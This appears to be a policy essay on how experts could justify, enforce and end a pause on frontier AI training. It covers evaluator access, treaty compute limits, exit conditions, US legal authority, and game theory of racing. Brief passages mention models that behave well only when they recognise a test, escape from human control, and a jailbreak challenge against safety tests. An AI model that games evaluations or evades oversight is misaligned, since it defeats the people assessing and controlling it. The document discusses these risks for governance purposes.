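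The industry's main answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out those that hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

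An embedded evaluator with access to internal plans could settle some of the questions about the six-week delay, such as when Anthropic had meant to start training, what it did with its computers in the meantime and whether the promised security work was finished. The November study of research speed shows how useful deeper access can be, although it began before the new arrangement. METR concluded from internal data that the public version of the August report understated how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

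METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would help other developers go faster too. That is a serious reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that it relied on redacted evidence. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of material they can't see, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A better solution would be a regulator that could read the full evidence without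 publishing it.

METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of the models it needs for its research. Accenture's independence is more doubtful, because it formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. A consultancy that sells services based on a model has a reason not to find it dangerous. Even an evaluator with no such ties works at the company's invitation, and a company that dislikes a critical report could choose another evaluator next time.

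Embedded evaluators also cannot stop a training run. They can publish a warning, but the company can continue training anyway. Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block training or internal use of a model if they consider the risks unacceptable. Until governments grant that power, an evaluator who finds that a safeguard is missing has to persuade the company to wait.

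## Could a pause on frontier AI training be justified, defended and ended on expert evidence?

Expert evidence could more easily justify starting a pause on frontier AI training than ending one. To start a pause, a government needs evidence of a serious danger and of missing safeguards, and developers' own accident reports now provide some of both. But several proposals would end the pause only when experts find that more powerful systems are safe, and nobody yet knows how to establish that. In the United States, the government would probably also need a new law, however good its evidence.

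### What each proposal asks of experts

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months and said companies should build powerful systems only once they were confident that "their risks will be manageable". During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The second standard is much stricter. The British academies called the risks of fracking manageable while expecting some tremors, but they could not have promised that it was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. No major developer paused, so nobody had to decide which standard applied.

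In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost every mental task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the statement as saying the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. India's environment minister set two similar conditions for Bt brinjal in 2010, and India never met them. Consensus is also harder to reach than a majority. Scientists at Asilomar resumed their work even though four or five of those present opposed the organisers' statement.

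Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this demand into a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models, although training many of these took more operations than the treaty would allow. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the limit.

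The treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let developers build the same model with less computation.

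Scher and colleagues rely on little expert evidence to justify starting a halt. They note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government should accept such a risk. They concede that nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, so they set a deliberately cautious limit. They expect the halt to last until safeguards exist, "potentially decades".

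More than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of pause in October 2026. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making "inference-only" chips, which can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the group, told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years. Existing chips would have to be registered and monitored in the meantime. Experts would have to verify that nobody was training new models, but the plan as he describes it doesn't require them to agree that AI has become safe.

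The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on 30 November 2026 that would stop only developers who lack particular safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation with five elements, including a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. Under his proposal, regulators could stop the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to WPXI. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei suggests no values for them. In June, Anthropic (2026) had proposed that developers show how they have reduced catastrophic risks and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results.

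In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with evidence that people can still supervise what the models do. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures.

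| Proposal | What would stop | What would let it resume | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months, then confidence that risks are manageable | Nobody named |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Solutions to the main risks, possibly after decades | Member states, led by the US and China |
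| Inference-only chips, 2026 | Production of chips that can train models | The end of a term of about ten years | The US and China |
| Amodei, 2026 | Training or use beyond a threshold without matching safeguards | Better safety and security | A government agency |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | Crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards | A demonstration that the safeguards work | Developers, under shared standards |

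Amodei opposes a pause and does not consider his plan one, but in practice it would require a company that couldn't show adequate safeguards to stop until it could. A government that took the conditions in a conditional safety finding seriously would act the same way. How strict the plan is depends on thresholds that nobody has written yet.

### Who would decide that it was safe to resume?

Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for dissolving the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most only let a country leave early, typically after "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. An AI agreement designed to end based on evidence would therefore have few precedents.

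Finke compares possible exit conditions partly by their accuracy (how well they track the real level of risk) and partly by how easily everyone can verify them. A condition that does well on both is hard to find. Anyone can check whether a fixed date has passed, but the date doesn't track risk. Progress in safety research is more relevant but harder to measure. A period without AI accidents would be easier to verify, but it would show only that the permitted models were fairly safe. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

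A council of experts might decide instead, and could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might disagree with the council about how much unemployment matters compared with a loss of control, or might be willing to take more risk than its members. These are questions of risk management, and few governments would sign an agreement that let experts settle them.

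The council could have a narrower task, such as judging whether anyone can still trick a model into producing dangerous material. Finke describes a study in which testers together spent 3,000 hours trying to do this. Many succeeded in some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded in all of them. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A council that had relied on the first result would soon have been proved wrong, so it should require a public challenge before accepting any such test.

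Finke's own plan is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for resuming development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The member states would have to approve the conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

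Postponing the conditions for resuming training is sensible when nobody can yet write good ones, but it also postpones the main disagreement until a time when some members will be impatient to restart. They could reject reasonable conditions and wait for the agreement to lapse. It would be safer to settle the less contentious conditions, such as secure storage for model weights, at the start and leave only the unsolved scientific questions for later.

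Domestic law has a similar gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal provisions for halting AI systems, concludes that these provisions "almost entirely neglect" how to restart a system in stages as evidence accumulates.

### Would a pause be extended by default?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, which studies AI trends, warned in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that a pause might become indefinite. He observed that some moratoria, such as the one on recombinant DNA, had ended quickly, while others, such as those on human cloning, had become lasting bans.

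His worry is strongest if the pause ends only when developers prove that the next model is safe, because no set of tests can prove that. The officials in charge also have an incentive to keep extending the pause, even if the danger has fallen. If they lift it and a catastrophe follows, the public will blame them, but few people will blame them for a medicine that was never invented because of the pause.

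The earlier cases partly support him. India's moratorium on Bt brinjal and England's on fracking both required evidence that nobody knew how to provide, and neither ended because someone had provided it. But scientists resumed recombinant DNA work after agreeing on containment, the EU began approving GM crops again after it had passed labelling rules, and the US government lifted its 2014 pause on virus research when it adopted a review procedure. In these three cases, the people who wanted to resume could act to meet the condition without first proving that the technology was harmless. The cases are few and varied, and governments that set achievable conditions may simply have been keener to resume. Even so, the cases suggest that the wording of the exit condition matters a great deal.

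One reply to Barnett is to set an end date. Under Finke's plan, supporters of the pause would have to win a new agreement after five years, and without one, training could resume. That largely answers the objection that a pause would be extended by default, but it creates the opposite danger that the pause will expire before anyone has solved the problem. An end date also doesn't guarantee that a pause will end on time. Minnesota's legislature kept renewing its emergency relief for mortgage debtors until it had lasted nine years.

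Graded thresholds, which Amodei and OpenAI favour, are a better reply. A developer would only have to show that its safeguards were adequate for the next step, for example that people could still monitor a slightly more capable model, without proving anything about superintelligence. Asilomar's participants similarly matched containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. But success at the early steps may create false confidence about later ones, especially if a model learns to behave well only when it recognises a test. The last threshold before a model could escape human control would still require something close to the proof that Barnett considers impossible, so an indefinite pause might be the right outcome at that step.

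The law also has to specify what happens if the evaluators miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which a federal body must test models before release, but developers may release them if that body misses a deadline. This default is the reverse of the one Barnett fears. Developers would benefit from a slow and underfunded evaluator, whereas if they had to wait for the results, they would have a reason to support a bigger budget for it. A law could make developers wait but require the evaluator to explain any delay publicly and allow appeals to a court.

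### How much time would a pause buy?

A pause can also be much less effective than its length suggests. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a pause at the start of development delays its end by less than the length of the pause, because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits.

Suppose a company can do one unit of work in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, as it acquires more chips. It would finish a three-unit project after two years. If it paused for the first year but kept buying chips, it would do two units in the second year and the last one in the first quarter of the third. The one-year pause would delay the project by only three months.

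People also remain exposed to the risks of existing models during a pause. If those models cause a risk of *h* per month, a pause of *δ* months adds a risk of *δ* × *h*. After the pause, the company moves through the later and perhaps more dangerous stages faster, because it has more chips. A pause during which nobody improves the safeguards could therefore leave people little safer. The inference-only proposal avoids much of this problem, because chips made during the pause would be useless for training afterwards.

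In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He considers this estimate slightly too low. Amodei also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, which Lifland expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development, but the difference between them is plausible, because a pause on one stage of training does little if work can continue elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore proposes a temporary pause on all improvements to frontier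 models, including those that companies use only internally. Regulators might enforce it by requiring developers to spend all their computing power on running existing models.

Over several years, better training methods would weaken a limit based on computation. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett (a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, not the Barnett of the 2023 debate), cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one within the treaty's limit after about four years at the slowest of these rates and little more than a year at the fastest.

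Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research effectively. This weakens Matthew Barnett's prediction in one respect, because a pause could stop working even if nobody repealed it. It also makes the five-year term in Finke's plan worrying, since the original limit might have lost most of its effect by the time members met to review it.

### Could the US government order a pause?

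John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised the main legal doubts about a moratorium on training large models in a commentary for the Brookings Institution in April 2023. He questioned whether any American government had the authority to impose one, and saw a possible conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Since then, the courts have strengthened his doubt about authority more than his doubt about free speech.

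No federal statute clearly authorises a general halt to AI training. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A ban on training would go much further than that order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Emergency economic powers are also a poor fit, because they concern threats from abroad and transactions involving foreign interests, whereas a pause would mainly stop American companies from using their own computers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Learning Resources v. Trump that these powers did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The case did not concern AI, but judges would be sceptical of a president who relied on the same law to stop training.

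A regulator who stretched an older statute would have a similar problem. The Supreme Court held in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make a decision of vast economic and political importance. Halting the work of some of the country's most valuable companies would surely qualify. A treaty might not solve the problem either, since many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. It would be better for Congress to give an agency the power explicitly, as Amodei proposes. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also proposes letting states adopt stricter rules and keeping developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

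A developer could argue that training a model is a form of speech, or a necessary step towards it. American appeals courts have recognised that computer code can be speech. But in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), one of them held that the government may regulate what code does, as long as the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. A limit on computation applies regardless of the model's output, so it should have a reasonable chance of passing this test. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting Congress's concerns about national security. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Neither court ruled on training, so the question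 remains open.

The draft treaty's restrictions on research are harder to defend, because forbidding scientists to publish a better training method would target what they write. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. A government could more easily defend restrictions on large AI experiments than restrictions on publishing ideas.

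Even with clear authority, an agency would have to explain its choices. Hornbeck won its case over the Gulf drilling moratorium partly because officials could not justify stopping wells in water deeper than 500 feet. A limit of 10^24 operations would be open to the same challenge, especially since its authors admit that nobody knows where the danger begins. The agency could say it chose a cautious figure because of that uncertainty, but it would need to show why 10^24 was more reasonable than 10^25, and why existing models above the limit could stay in use. If Congress wrote the figure into the statute, the agency would not have to defend it, just as California's legislature did not have to meet the test for agencies when it halted new reactors.

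Graded thresholds would create more decisions to challenge. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements about blocking a model. Lifland supports the power to block a model but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He is probably right, though judges do not demand certainty. An agency could defend a contested judgement if it published its criteria in advance, heard the developer's case, and explained why it gave more weight to a failed containment test than to a favourable rating. Evidence that the developer had asked the agency to keep secret would be harder to use, but judges can examine confidential documents in private.

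Court delays would matter more here than they did in the drilling case. According to William Fithian, a statistician who worked on the inference-only proposal, training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months. If a judge suspended a pause for that long, a developer could finish a comparable model before the government won its appeal. Peter Barnett points out that nobody could then verify that the developer had deleted every copy. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring courts to decide such cases within weeks, which would also protect a developer that the agency had stopped without good reason.

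### How far do the earlier cases apply?

Fracking tremors shook part of Lancashire, and the harm ended soon after the work did. A dangerous AI model might do damage in many countries at once. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Peter Barnett notes that the finished model can run on a few, so a thief would not need a large data centre. The potential harm from AI is therefore more like that from mirror bacteria than that from shale gas. For this reason, an unfavourable review should carry more weight than it did for fracking, and a favourable one should meet a higher standard.

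In the worked example, where a pause forgoes benefits worth 15 and the possible net loss is 300, going ahead required 95% confidence that regulation would work. If the loss is a thousand times greater, the required confidence rises to 99.995%. No current assessment of frontier AI could support that much confidence. However, a long pause on AI might also forgo far greater benefits than a pause on fracking, because it could delay treatments for many diseases. If those benefits were a thousand times greater too, the required confidence would return to 95%. People who disagree about a pause may therefore agree about the danger but expect very different benefits from AI.

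The comparison also depends on which activity the reviewers assess. Developers can stop a training run, and the partly trained model does no harm if it cannot get out of the computers it runs on. A favourable finding about containment is therefore more useful than a general assurance that the model is aligned.

Geologists outside Cuadrilla could measure the tremors at Preston New Road independently. With AI, the developers hold most of the important evidence, so their favourable reviews of their own systems deserve less weight. A developer's admission that its safeguards failed deserves more, because the developer has little to gain from making it. But a leading company might exaggerate the general danger of AI to obtain rules that burden its rivals, so a detailed account of its own failures is better evidence than a warning about failures across the industry.

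AI risk assessments also go out of date much faster than geological ones. The academies' account of Lancashire's rocks was still useful in 2019, but a developer may finish two new models within months of publishing a risk report. This weakens favourable findings most. If evaluators find that a model can't carry out a cyberattack alone, its successor still might, but if they find that it can, its successor probably can too, unless the developer has added safeguards. Warnings can also become outdated. The open letter's signatories wanted developers to stop at GPT-4, and developers have since released far more capable models without the kind of catastrophe the signatories feared. That doesn't show they were wrong to worry, but a government should not keep a limit in place merely because experts once considered it prudent. Reviews should therefore take place before each major training run, and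 again if the model turns out more capable than its developer predicted.

A favourable review carries more weight in a national decision when there is foreign competition. England could leave its shale gas underground without losing it to another country, but a country that pauses AI training may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues think that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. By then the United States would have lost its lead, and the pause would have done little to prevent dangerous AI. But a favourable review can also encourage a country to race, because it makes racing look safer.

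*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to study the choice between pausing and racing. A simplified version has two equally matched countries. Winning the race to superintelligence is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. Each country that races adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose *C*.

- If *C* is below about 2.3, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.
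- If *C* is between about 2.3 and 2.8, each does better by pausing only if the other pauses too.
- If *C* is above about 2.8, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

Experts can't decide how much a country should value winning, but they can change its estimate of the danger. If a review persuaded both governments that racing added only a 5% risk, *C* would have to exceed 9 before either preferred to join the other in a pause. A review that persuaded both of a higher risk would lower that threshold. Shared evidence is therefore more useful for an international pause than a national panel's report, which the other side might dismiss as a trick.

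The two governments would also need to check each other's compliance. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new monitoring technology. Fithian expects large violations to be hard to hide because training a frontier model occupies so many chips for months. Both arguments are more persuasive for a pause that starts soon than for one that lasts until training needs far fewer chips.

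Finally, developers can run trials on small AI models, but these reveal less than a test well does in fracking. One well in Lancashire gave some idea of how the next would behave in similar rock. A small model may lack the abilities that make a large one dangerous, such as recognising that it is in a test. A favourable trial should therefore count for less than it would with fracking, but an unfavourable one should count fully, since a developer that can't contain a weak model has no good reason to assume it can contain a stronger one.

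This is also an argument against stopping all training. Safety researchers need models to study, and a complete halt might leave them unable to meet the condition for ending it. The draft treaty allows small training runs, and the inference-only plan would let researchers keep examining existing models. The most useful exception would be for experiments that test a named safeguard on isolated computers, with an outside evaluator who can stop the run. The next experiment could be somewhat larger if the safeguard worked; otherwise the developer would have to fix it and repeat the experiment at the same size.
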